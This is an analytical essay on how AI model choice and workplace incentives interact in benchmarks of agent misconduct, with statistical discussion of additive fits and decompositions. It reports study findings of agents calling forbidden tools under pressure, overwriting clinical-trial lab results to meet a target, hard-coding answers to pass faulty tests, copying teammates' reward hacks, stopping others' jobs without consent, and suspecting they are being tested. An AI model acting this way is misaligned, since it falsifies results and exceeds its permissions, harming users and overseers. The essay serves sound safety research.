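Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash fail at almost identical rates without pressure. Under pressure, Gemini fails more than six times as often as Claude, and its failure rate rises by 65.5 points more than Claude's (the double difference). A firm that had chosen between them using a test without pressure would have had no warning of this gap. For o3-mini and GPT-4o, pressure reverses the ranking: o3-mini's failure rate is 10.9 points higher without pressure, but GPT-4o's is 12.9 points higher under full pressure. Across three runs of the whole benchmark, the standard deviation of each of these four rates was at most 0.4 points, so noise between runs can't explain the reversal.

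Some pairs come close to additivity. The rises for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by only 0.3 points, and those for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.5. But GPT-4o and Gemini match only because the comparison uses the two ends of the pressure scale. Gemini gets close to its maximum failure rate by the fourth of the 12 messages, while GPT-4o's rate climbs steadily. The average pressure level at failure is 1.1 for Gemini and 5.8 for GPT-4o. At moderate pressure the interaction is large, and a study that tested only the two ends of the scale would miss it.

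An additive specification fitted to the rates of all 12 AI models in both conditions reproduces 87% of the variation, or 89% in log-odds. This good overall fit comes mostly from large average differences between AI models, so it does not rule out a large interaction for an individual model. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the fit in rates predicts 27% without pressure and 55% with it, but the actual rates are 4% and 78%.

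It is less clear that pressure causes these differences. The test without pressure gives an agent one round of up to 12 turns, while the full test gives it up to 13 rounds and counts a failure in any of them. The score would therefore rise even if the messages had no effect. If GPT-4o's chance of failing stayed at 4.7% in every round and the rounds were independent, it would fail in 46.5% of scenarios by the end. The observed rate is 46.1%. The calculated rate is an upper limit if the chance of failure stays constant across rounds, because some scenarios are more tempting than others and repeated failures would tend to occur in the same ones. Of the 12 AI models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds its limit, with 77.8% against 39%.

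For Gemini 2.0 Flash, something about the later rounds must have made failure more likely. It could have been the pressure, or the frustration of using a tool that never works. For the other models, we can't tell from the totals alone whether pressure had any effect. Sehwag and colleagues do have other evidence that it did. With GPT-4o, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, and many agents cited the pressure in their explanations. The timing is suggestive, but every round after the first opens with a pressure message, so the effect of pressure is hard to separate from the effect of starting a new round. A cleaner test would run some agents through 13 rounds with neutral reminders instead of pressure messages.

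Sehwag and colleagues also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving its description and the warnings unchanged. Under full pressure, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 47.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate had risen the most in the pressure test but barely changed with the new name, going from 77.8% to 78.6%, so an AI model that responds strongly to one change in its surroundings may not respond to another.

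### Targets and direct orders

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios, each in two versions that differ only in how firmly they state a performance target. The "incentivized" version mentions the target and what depends on it, while the "mandated" version orders the agent to meet it. Neither version tells the agent to break any rules.

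In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial, which needs 50 eligible patients a day to avoid cancellation. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 have lab results that meet the criterion. When given the order, the AI model MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the other 25 results were probably data-entry errors, and overwrote them with qualifying values.

A 2026 revision of the study covers 12 newer AI models. These are five of them, with the share of runs that ended in an intentional violation:

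| AI model | Target only, % | Direct order, % | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | −7.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5 | 35.0 | +12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5 | 45.0 | +17.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4 | 69.2 | +12.8 |

GPT-5.5 behaves slightly worse than gpt-oss-20b when the prompt only states a target, but much better when the prompt gives an order, a double difference of 20 points. Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why an order sometimes makes an agent behave better. Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and a blunt demand for a result may resemble a harmful request closely enough to trigger that training, while a stated target doesn't.

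This evidence is much weaker than it looks in the table. With 40 scenarios per version, the standard error of the double difference is about 9 points, and the pair is one of 66 that a reader could pick out. A fairer test uses all the AI models together. In 80 cases, an AI model broke the rules in only one version of a scenario, 50 times under the order and 30 times under the target. If an order changed every AI model's log-odds equally, each model's cases would split in about that ratio, apart from chance. GPT-5.5's cases split one to four, and gpt-oss-120b's eight to one. But even with no interaction, chance would produce differences as large as those in the full set about one time in six (a chi-squared statistic of 14.2 with 10 degrees of freedom). The data are compatible with additivity in log-odds, but also with large interactions, because most of the AI models have fewer than ten such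 cases.

The contrast between the two versions is also mild, since both put the agent under some pressure. Replacing the target with an order raised the violation rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, while the AI models' overall rates ranged from 0 to 63%. Changing the setting could matter far more. In two scenarios that involve nearly the same check on experimental data, the AI models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the agent was preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal.

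Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. This is encouraging about its conduct but is little evidence of how sensitive it is to incentives. Li and colleagues calculate that the model's true chance of failing in a new scenario could still be as high as 8.8%.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem. It placed ten AI models in dilemmas where breaking the rules would protect either the model or the person it works for. Most of the models broke the rules in more than 65% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in more than 98%. Rates that close to 100% can hide the effect of stronger incentives. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the scenarios and simulated the environment's responses, which may have made the dilemmas unusually likely to lead it to break the rules.

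### Tuned scenarios and suspected tests

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in the earliest versions of their environments, so they rewrote the scenarios until violations appeared, in some cases after about a dozen attempts. Lynch and colleagues listed similar adjustments. Revising scenarios until a model misbehaves is a reasonable way to show that a failure can happen, but it can distort estimates of what causes the failure.

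Suppose a team writes a scenario with a threat of replacement and sees no misconduct. It rewrites the scenario until the AI model misbehaves, then deletes the threat and sees less misconduct. Some decline was likely anyway, because the team had tuned the rest of the scenario to work alongside the threat. If it did all the tuning on AI model A, the threat's estimated effect will also be inflated for A relative to AI model B, and the result will look like an interaction. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing each revision on randomly chosen AI models and random combinations of factors. They think the comparisons between factors are reasonably reliable, but they are less confident about comparisons between AI models and don't know how far the results carry over to workplaces not designed to provoke misconduct.

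AI models can also notice that they are in a test. This matters more when AI models differ in how often they notice or in how they react. Suppose A and B would both cheat more under a threat in a real firm, but in the experiment the threat makes the scenario look staged. B notices this and behaves well, while A doesn't notice and cheats more. The experiment then shows a large interaction between AI model and threat because B is better than A at detecting experiments.

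In the UK study, researchers looked for suspicion of being tested in transcripts from AI models whose reasoning they could read, and found it most often in the Claude 4.5 models. In the environment about reviewing copies for reward hacking, Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 47% of transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 in 85% and Haiku 4.5 in 91%. Sonnet's violation rate of 1.2% there, which is one side of the crossover with Llama, may therefore partly reflect its suspicion that it was being tested.

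The incentives affected how suspicious the AI models were. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds that a Claude 4.5 model would suspect a test, but at most doubled them, which surprised the researchers because the scenarios discuss both at length. Human review and the likely success of a violation mattered about as much, even though the scenarios mention them more subtly. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 agents in scenarios with no malicious input, found that framing affects conduct too. Changing an agent's persona, or whether its situation was framed as real, strongly affected the rate of misconduct, while technical settings such as the decoding strategy made little difference.

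A model's suspicion that it is being tested may raise the measured violation rate or lower it. In one transcript, Haiku 4.5 had to review a security alert about an AI system copying itself out of the company. It decided that the situation was a test and refused to take part. Järviniemi and colleagues counted this as a violation because the model never passed the alert on to a human. They considered estimating how suspicion affects violations with all other factors held fixed, but found no strong evidence in either direction.

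Suspicion probably doesn't explain goal conflict's largest effect on the Claude 4.5 models, which occurred in the chip-purchase environment. Suspicion appeared in only 6% of transcripts there for Opus, 11% for Sonnet and 19% for Haiku. However, these figures would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

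## Experiments that change the organization around an AI model

In the experiments on goals, threats and pressure, each agent worked alone. A firm also gives its agents roles, colleagues and a share of the work, all of which are part of the firm effect. An experimenter can study this part by giving an AI model the same task twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents that all run on that model. The difference in conduct is an organization effect. A study needs at least two AI models to show whether this effect interacts with the choice of model.

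### One agent against a team

The most detailed comparison is Anthropic's *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 12 tasks to five AI models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs in which a client asked for a business proposal and the tempting answer resembled conduct that had led to a US federal enforcement action. In the team version, agents with roles such as research director and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing anything, so that role-playing was less likely to explain any difference between the two versions.

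The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. In both tasks, no program could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one. In the team version, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code.

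AI judges scored each consulting proposal from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business rubric came from consulting competitions and covered topics such as innovation and cost savings. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and covered topics such as discrimination and privacy. The software tasks needed no judge, and their ethics scores depended on the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

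With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 7-point ethics scale, while the teams did much better on business. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer lending, and according to its data, poorer households and some minority communities were its most profitable customers. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and refinancing loans every 18 months, with paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

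Transcripts suggest how this happens. Agents given narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles first. Of the 50 recommended articles, 88% were false, compared with 20% in a single-agent run.

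Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found only small differences between structures. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics had a clearer effect.

### How the gap varies with the AI model

For Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, Shen and colleagues fitted a regression whose interaction term is the double difference. The table shows their ethics estimates converted to points out of 100, with a single Opus 4.1 agent's score set to zero on each task.

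| Task | Opus 4.1, single | Opus 4.1, team | Opus 4.5, single | Opus 4.5, team | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0 | −48.3 | +6.6 | +2.1 | 43.8 |
| News | 0 | −14.2 | +21.3 | +7.1 | 0.0 |
| Sepsis | 0 | −15.4 | +2.4 | +1.7 | 14.7 |

On the consulting tasks, switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raises a single agent's score by 6.6 points and a team's by 50.4. The sepsis task shows a smaller version of the same pattern. On the news task, the switch adds 21.3 points in both organizations, so the effects are additive and the team's disadvantage stays the same. Opus 4.5 scores higher than Opus 4.1 in every comparison, so neither interaction is a crossover.

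Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, although they were clearest in a version of the experiment whose prompts told agents to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1's single agents and teams scored about equally low for ethics, so the double difference between Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 is close to Opus 4.1's entire gap. GPT-5-mini's results are harder to interpret because its agents often failed to send emails or got the format wrong, so they barely worked as teams. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report that other laboratories' models had a lower baseline and a smaller gap.

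### Ceilings, refusals and the grader

Shen and colleagues conclude that on the consulting and sepsis tasks, the upgrade to Opus 4.5 specifically affected the gap between teams and single agents rather than improving conduct everywhere. But a ceiling effect could produce the same numbers. Opus 4.1's single agents averaged 6.86 out of 7 for ethics when they refused a consulting request and 5.75 when they complied, so they could gain at most 1.25 points, while the teams could gain at least 3. On the sepsis task, single Opus 4.5 agents scored close to the maximum, and single Opus 4.1 agents scored only 2.4 points lower out of 100. If Opus 4.5 were better by the same underlying amount in both organizations, only the teams would have had room to show it. Single agents did have room to improve on the news task, and the effects there were additive, which is some evidence for the ceiling explanation,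 though from only one task.

Even if the cause is a ceiling effect, the upgrade helps a team far more than a single agent on these two kinds of task. On harder tasks, where single agents also behave badly, it might help both about equally.

GPT-4.1's gap is probably small partly because no proposal can score below 1. A model whose single agents average less than 3.92 therefore can't have a gap as large as Opus 4.1's.

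Refusals could also explain the ethics gap, because they score near the top for ethics and single agents refused more often than teams did. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, Opus 4.1's gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so refusals account for about 22% of it. They ran this check only on Opus 4.1, and refusals may also help explain why Opus 4.5's gap is so small. Opus 4.5's consulting teams scored 58 points lower on business than Opus 4.1's teams, on a 100-point scale, and about the same as Opus 4.1's single agents. Opus 4.5's teams may have closed much of the ethics gap by declining the job or proposing something else. If so, the interaction is still real, and declining is better than writing a predatory lending plan, but the smaller gap wouldn't show that Opus 4.5's teams write more ethical proposals when they do what the client asked.

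The grader might also favor Claude, because its rubric came from Claude's constitution. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven judge models from different providers, and they asked people to rate 74 of Opus 4.1's proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, and the AI judges gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The AI judges may exaggerate the gap, but the human raters also scored single agents higher. The human ratings don't test the double difference, because they cover only one AI model.

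For the GPT models, Shen and colleagues wrote another rubric based on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. With this rubric, they also found differences between single agents and teams in only some scenarios, so the choice of Claude's constitution probably isn't why these gaps are small. The sepsis interaction doesn't depend on a rubric.

### Diffusion of responsibility

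Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models, four of them newer than those in the earlier study. Their standard team had a project manager and eight coders, with no messages between coders. They ran each pairing of AI model and organization about 30 times and reported the results by AI model, so their data can show an interaction between the two. The table gives the single agent's lead over the team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught and in points out of 100 for avoiding misinformation.

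| AI model | Gap on sepsis | Gap on news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

On the sepsis task, the single agent's lead over the standard team was 58.6 points larger for Mythos Preview than for Sonnet 4.6. This double difference is about six standard errors. Sonnet's single agent led its standard team by less than a point. A better-organized Sonnet team beat the standard one by 19 points, so the single agent was far from a perfect score, and a ceiling doesn't explain its small lead. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, but its standard team caught at most about 40% of cases, because its single agent led by about 59 points and could not have caught more than 100%.

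The news gaps differ much less. Each has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so chance could account for most of the variation, including Mythos Preview's low figure. Both studies therefore find a clear interaction on the sepsis task and results compatible with additivity on the news task. However, Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was 15.4 points in the first study and 4.7 in the second. The studies differ in several ways that might matter, including that the coders approved one another's work only in the first. A gap measured with one kind of team may not hold for another.

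Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm on their own fail to do so in a group. A coder that writes one module may never run the finished program, or may see that the program misses sepsis cases and leave the problem to someone else. An AI annotator read every transcript and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The average gap across the five models fell from 24.1 points to 3.9 when the regression controlled for these three behaviors. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the experimenters assigned the organization at random but only observed the behaviors. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and Opus 4.7 was the only model for which they consistently explained part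 of it.

The best remedy also depended on the AI model. On the sepsis task, a group chat raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 54 points, nearly closing the gap, but lowered the Opus 4.6 team's score by 3. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder with authority to fix any part of the program. It raised the score of every model's team on this task by 11 to 84 points.

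An additive regression on the sepsis data, covering five AI models and six organizations, explains 21% of the variation between runs, with 5 percentage points from the model effects and 16 from the organization effects. Judging from the gains for each model, adding an interaction term for every pairing of model and organization would explain roughly another 12 points, about three-quarters as much as the organization effects.

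Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consulting tasks. They confirmed the gap for Opus 4.1 and found some gap for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the other models. These comparisons leave out runs that produced no proposal, which excluded up to 124 of 150 runs for single Sonnet 4.6 agents told to put business first. The comparison then includes only the few single agents that went along with the request, which could make the single agent look worse than it was.

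### One coordinator or an agent for each person

Teams can also fail when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator that serves everyone with a team in which each person has their own agent. Their 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code. They measured how well the group performed, so an interaction in their results is not evidence about misconduct.

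The clinic results cover five AI models. Urgent patients called a clinic with no free appointments, and an agent succeeded if it booked the patient in time and rebooked whoever lost their appointment. The first three columns of figures below cover the half of the scenarios in which a patient's details arrived in pieces over several calls. The last column gives the drop when each patient's details arrived in a single call.

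| AI model | Coordinator, % | Team, % | Drop in points | Drop with details in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6 | 56.9 | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3 | 67.9 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2 | 44.9 | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 14.8 | 3.5 |

GPT-5.6-sol is the best coordinator, 8 points ahead of Opus 5, but its team is 13.3 points behind Opus 5's. When each patient's details arrive in one call, GPT-5.6-sol is ahead of Opus 5 in both organizations. A clinic would need to know how it will divide the work and how information will reach the agents before choosing an AI model.

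Some of the differences may come from the experimental setup rather than the trained models. Paliskara and colleagues requested medium reasoning effort from the GPT models and low effort from Qwen, but did not request an effort level for the Claude models. They also selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle, which could widen Sonnet's measured gap.

The computing-budget scenarios come closer to misconduct. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. These differences between AI models are large, but they can't be used to calculate a double difference, because a coordinator has no colleagues whose jobs it could stop or shrink. The same problem arises whenever only one of the organizations being compared creates the opportunity for a violation.

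### Colleagues who cheat

Agents also learn from seeing which shortcuts the system accepts from their teammates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by hard-coding the expected answer. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

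The first 14 of the 17 experiments used a single AI model, GPT-5.6-luna, so they could measure only organization effects. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Much of this influence depended on what an agent could see. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. The AI model was the same throughout, so the extra cheating is part of the firm effect, and a firm could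 probably remove much of it by controlling which records its agents see.

The last three experiments included other AI models, and they do show an interaction. One of them varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| AI model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in view, % | With one, % | Rise in points | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 52 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 77 | 62 |
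| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 41 | 6.7 |

The double difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6-terra is 36 points, about four standard errors, and it is also large in log-odds. Their ranking reverses too, but the reversal is less certain because the 8-point gap with no cheat visible could be chance. GPT-5.6-luna's rise is hard to compare with the others in points because it ended close to the ceiling. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

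But Claude models don't always resist bad colleagues. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a teammate's cheat, Opus 5 did so much less often, and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

Peer influence complicates any comparison of whole teams. Vaid could plant a cheat in the record and measure how each AI model responded. But in Shen and Srinivasan's teams, every agent ran on the same model, so replacing the model also replaced all the colleagues. A large gap between a single agent and a team could mean that the model reacts badly to teamwork, that it makes a bad colleague, or both.

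Team size alone can also produce an interaction. Suppose an agent running on model A cheats in 2% of tasks and one running on model B in 10%, whether it works alone or in a team. In a team of nine independent agents, the chance that at least one cheats is about 17% for A and 61% for B. The gap between the models grows from 8 points to about 45, although no agent has changed its behavior. Contagion between agents could widen it further. To separate the effect of team size from contagion, an experimenter could put one agent running on A among eight running on B, then one running on B among eight running on A, and record what each agent does and what the team produces.

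## What additive estimates mean when effects are joint

An analyst can fit the additive specification however large the interactions are. The regression returns one number for each AI model and one for each firm, and records from real firms rarely cover enough pairings to reveal the interactions it omits. The A/B example, where Firm 2 puts more sales pressure on its agents than Firm 1, shows what the numbers mean when there are interactions.

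### A model effect is an average over firms

With equal weight on the four pairings, the additive fit looks like this:

| | Actual rate, % | Additive fit, % |
|---|---|---|
| A at Firm 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| B at Firm 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| A at Firm 2 | 20 | 27.5 |
| B at Firm 2 | 45 | 37.5 |

B is 5 points better than A at Firm 1 and 25 points worse at Firm 2. The additive fit averages these gaps, so its estimate is that B is 10 points worse at both firms. If the owner of Firm 1 relied on that estimate, they would choose A, which breaks rules twice as often as B there.

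The average also depends on how common each kind of firm is. If 90% of firms are like Firm 1, the average is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 25 = −2, so B looks 2 points better than A. If five firms in six are like Firm 1, the average is 0 and the two models look identical. A "model effect" therefore partly reflects which firms use the model, and a ranking of models can go out of date because firms raised their sales targets, even if no developer has released anything new.

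The regression may not even produce the average that the analyst expects. With firm effects included, it takes a weighted average of the gaps between A and B within each firm. Each firm's weight is its number of tasks, times the share that A handles, times the share that B handles, so firms that split their tasks evenly count most for their size. Suppose all firms run the same number of tasks, the 90% that are like Firm 1 give B a tenth of their tasks, and the rest split their tasks equally. The two groups then get weights of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. B comes out about 2 points worse than A in the regression, but 2 points better in a simple average over the same firms.

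Firm effects have the same weakness, because the gap between the firms is 10 points for A and 40 for B. The estimated gap is 13 points if B does 10% of the work at both firms and 37 points if it does 90%. A regulator who ranked firms by their estimated effects would judge Firm 2 more harshly in years when B was popular.

### Errors that spread to other pairings

So far, each firm has used both AI models. In real data most pairings are missing, and the regression has to compare some models indirectly. Suppose strong pressure exactly doubles every model's rate of rule-breaking, and consider three new models, K, L and M:

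| Rule-breaking, % | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 10 |
| L | 12 | 24 (nobody has tried it) |
| M | 10 (nobody has tried it) | 20 |

L would be worse than M at either firm. But K is the only model that both firms have run, and its rate is 5 points higher at Firm 2, so the regression applies that 5-point gap to every model. It predicts a rate of 17% for L at Firm 2, below M's 20%, and so ranks M as worse by 3 points. Taking logarithms of the rates would fix this example, but not the A/B crossover.

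Crippa derived the general form of this error for interactions like Tukey's, in which the outcome is α + ψ + βαψ and the single number β sets the strength of the interaction. If an analyst omits the last term, the error in each estimated effect is β times a weighted sum of the omitted αψ products. The weights depend on the whole network of who has worked where, so an interaction between two pairings can distort the estimate for a worker who was in neither.

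Crippa's worked example has three workers and three firms, with six of the nine pairings observed and no noise. More productive workers tend to be at more productive firms, with a correlation of about 0.3 across the observed pairings. With β set to 3, the correlation between the additive estimates is only 0.02, so an analyst would conclude there was no sorting.

We can trace part of the error by hand. The third worker has only worked at the third firm, where their outcome is 8 units below the first worker's, but the regression estimates the gap between them at 2.75 units. This difference arises because the second worker is 25 units ahead of the first at one firm and 4 ahead at another, while the additive specification allows only one gap between them, estimated at 14.5. Using this single gap lowers the third firm's estimated effect, which raises the third worker's.

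Sorting matters for AI because a regulator may want to know whether the models most prone to cheating end up at the firms with the harshest incentives. Additive estimates could hide such a pattern. Errors in the estimated model effects would also carry over into any later study that used them as data, for example to find out which training methods produce safer models.

A complete grid prevents some of this. Crippa notes that when every worker has been at every firm, the additive estimates either keep the workers in their true order or reverse the order for everyone. An experimenter who tests every AI model under every incentive therefore avoids the mistake in the regression with L and M. However, Crippa's result assumes an interaction of Tukey's form. Even with a complete grid, a single average can't describe two models that respond to pressure in unrelated ways.

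### Dividing a rise in rule-breaking

Suppose the two firms differ only in their sales pressure, and an owner switches from running model A under weak pressure to running model B under strong pressure. Rule-breaking rises from 10% to 45%. How much of the 35-point rise is due to the AI model, and how much to the incentives?

Economists often answer such questions by changing one factor at a time. If we change the AI model first, the rate goes from 10% to 5%, then to 45% when we raise the pressure. If we raise the pressure first, the rate goes from 10% to 20%, then to 45% when we change the model. The table shows these two answers and two others.

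| Method | AI model | Incentives | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the AI model first | −5 | +40 | |
| Change the incentives first | +25 | +10 | |
| Three-part split | −5 | +10 | +30 |
| Shapley average | +10 | +25 | |

The developer of B would presumably prefer the first answer, and whoever set the sales targets would prefer the second. Both answers use the same four rates and add up to 35. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2013) proved that the order stops mattering only when every interaction is zero. Trying several orders is therefore a quick check on additivity, though it needs rates for the pairings in between.

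Biewen gives the example of East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment rose sharply and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Raising unemployment in the 1990 economy would have almost no effect on the income distribution, because people without jobs were not much poorer than the rest, but raising it in the economy of a few years later would have an extreme effect. An economist could therefore make unemployment look trivial or decisive by choosing whether to change it before or after the income gap.

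Sometimes the order is known because the changes happened at different times. If the firm switched to B in March and raised its targets in June, the switch lowered the rate by 5 points and the new targets raised it by 40. But calculating the effects this way counts the whole interaction as part of whichever change came second. If the firm had raised its targets first, the final rate would have been the same, but the figures for the two changes would have been very different.

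The three-part split, which Biewen recommends, leaves the interaction undivided:

$$y_{B2} - y_{A1} = (y_{B1} - y_{A1}) + (y_{A2} - y_{A1}) + \Delta$$

The first two terms are the effects each change would have on its own, and Δ is the double difference. This is the most informative of the four answers because a reader can work out the other three from it. But it depends on the starting point. For the change from B under strong pressure back to A under weak pressure, the separate effects are −25 for the AI model and −40 for the incentives, and the interaction is +30. An owner who remembered only that the AI model's own effect was −5 would badly misjudge what replacing it now could achieve.

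The Shapley average comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members according to what each adds on joining, averaged over every possible joining order. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it for economic models with strong interactions. They list four properties that no other method combines: the shares add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the shares scale with the outcome. With two factors, the method gives each its separate effect plus half of the interaction. In this example, the AI model gets −5 + 15 = 10 and the incentives get 10 + 15 = 25.

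Splitting the interaction equally is a choice that the data don't determine. It could be a sensible rule in a contract between a developer and a client who have agreed to share losses, but it is much less useful as a finding about causes. The resulting shares of 10 and 25 points are the same as the gaps that the additive regression gave when all four pairings had equal weight. An analyst who fits that regression to a balanced grid has therefore already split the interaction in half, perhaps without meaning to.

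A factor with a Shapley share of zero can still be harmful. Suppose Model A's rate is 10% at Firm 1 and 20% at Firm 2, while Model B's is 20% at Firm 1 and 10% at Firm 2. Going from Model A at Firm 1 to Model B at Firm 2 leaves the rate at 10%, and the model and the firm each get a share of zero, even though changing either one alone would have doubled the rate.

The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors, a drawback Biewen points out. Suppose the incentives in the A/B example consist of a sales target and a lack of audits, and the 30-point interaction appears only when B faces both. If the analyst counts these as two factors, the interaction splits three ways instead of two. The AI model's share falls from 10 points to 5, although no rate has changed.

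### Lewontin on variation and causes

Geneticists faced the same problem when they argued for decades about how much of a trait, such as height or IQ, comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argued that the question has no answer for an individual when the causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

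The usual way around this is to ask about differences between individuals instead. Analysis of variance divides the variation in a population into parts associated with genotype (an organism's genetic makeup), environment, their interaction, and noise. Heritability is the share associated with genotype. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on which genotypes and environments are common in the population.

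The A/B example behaves in the same way. Suppose each AI model does half of the work at every firm, and ignore noise:

| Firms like Firm 1 | Variation due to AI model, % | Due to firm, % | Due to interaction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10.5 | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| Five in six | 0 | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Nine in ten | 1.3 | 72.6 | 26.1 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI model's share can range from 0% to 100% while the four rates stay the same. In the last row, the AI model accounts for all the variation only because every firm has the same incentives. Incentives still matter, since strong pressure would raise B's rate from 5% to 45%.

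Lewontin's main target was an argument of this kind, in which some psychologists inferred from the high heritability of IQ that spending more on schools would do little good. Lewontin replied that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment does. Otherwise, no treatment could help people with inherited metabolic disorders.

A factor's share also doesn't predict how much variation would disappear if everyone had the same version of it. When nine firms in ten are like Firm 1, the variance of the rates in the A/B example is 77.5. If every firm then adopted B, there would be no differences between AI models, but the variance would rise to 144 because B is so sensitive to pressure. Lewontin described the same result when a breeder of plants or animals keeps only the genotype that responds most to its surroundings.

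Additivity is the one exception, because it makes the mix of environments irrelevant. Lewontin thought researchers assumed additivity largely because their conclusions depended on it, and he rejected two of their standard defenses. They argued that an additive formula is a good first approximation, but it is good only near the average of the population that supplied the data, so it can't justify conclusions about conditions far from that average. They also argued that studies usually find small interactions, but those studies tend to cover a narrow range of environments, where even curves that cross elsewhere can look parallel. An audit of A and B that covered only firms with weak pressure would have the same problem.

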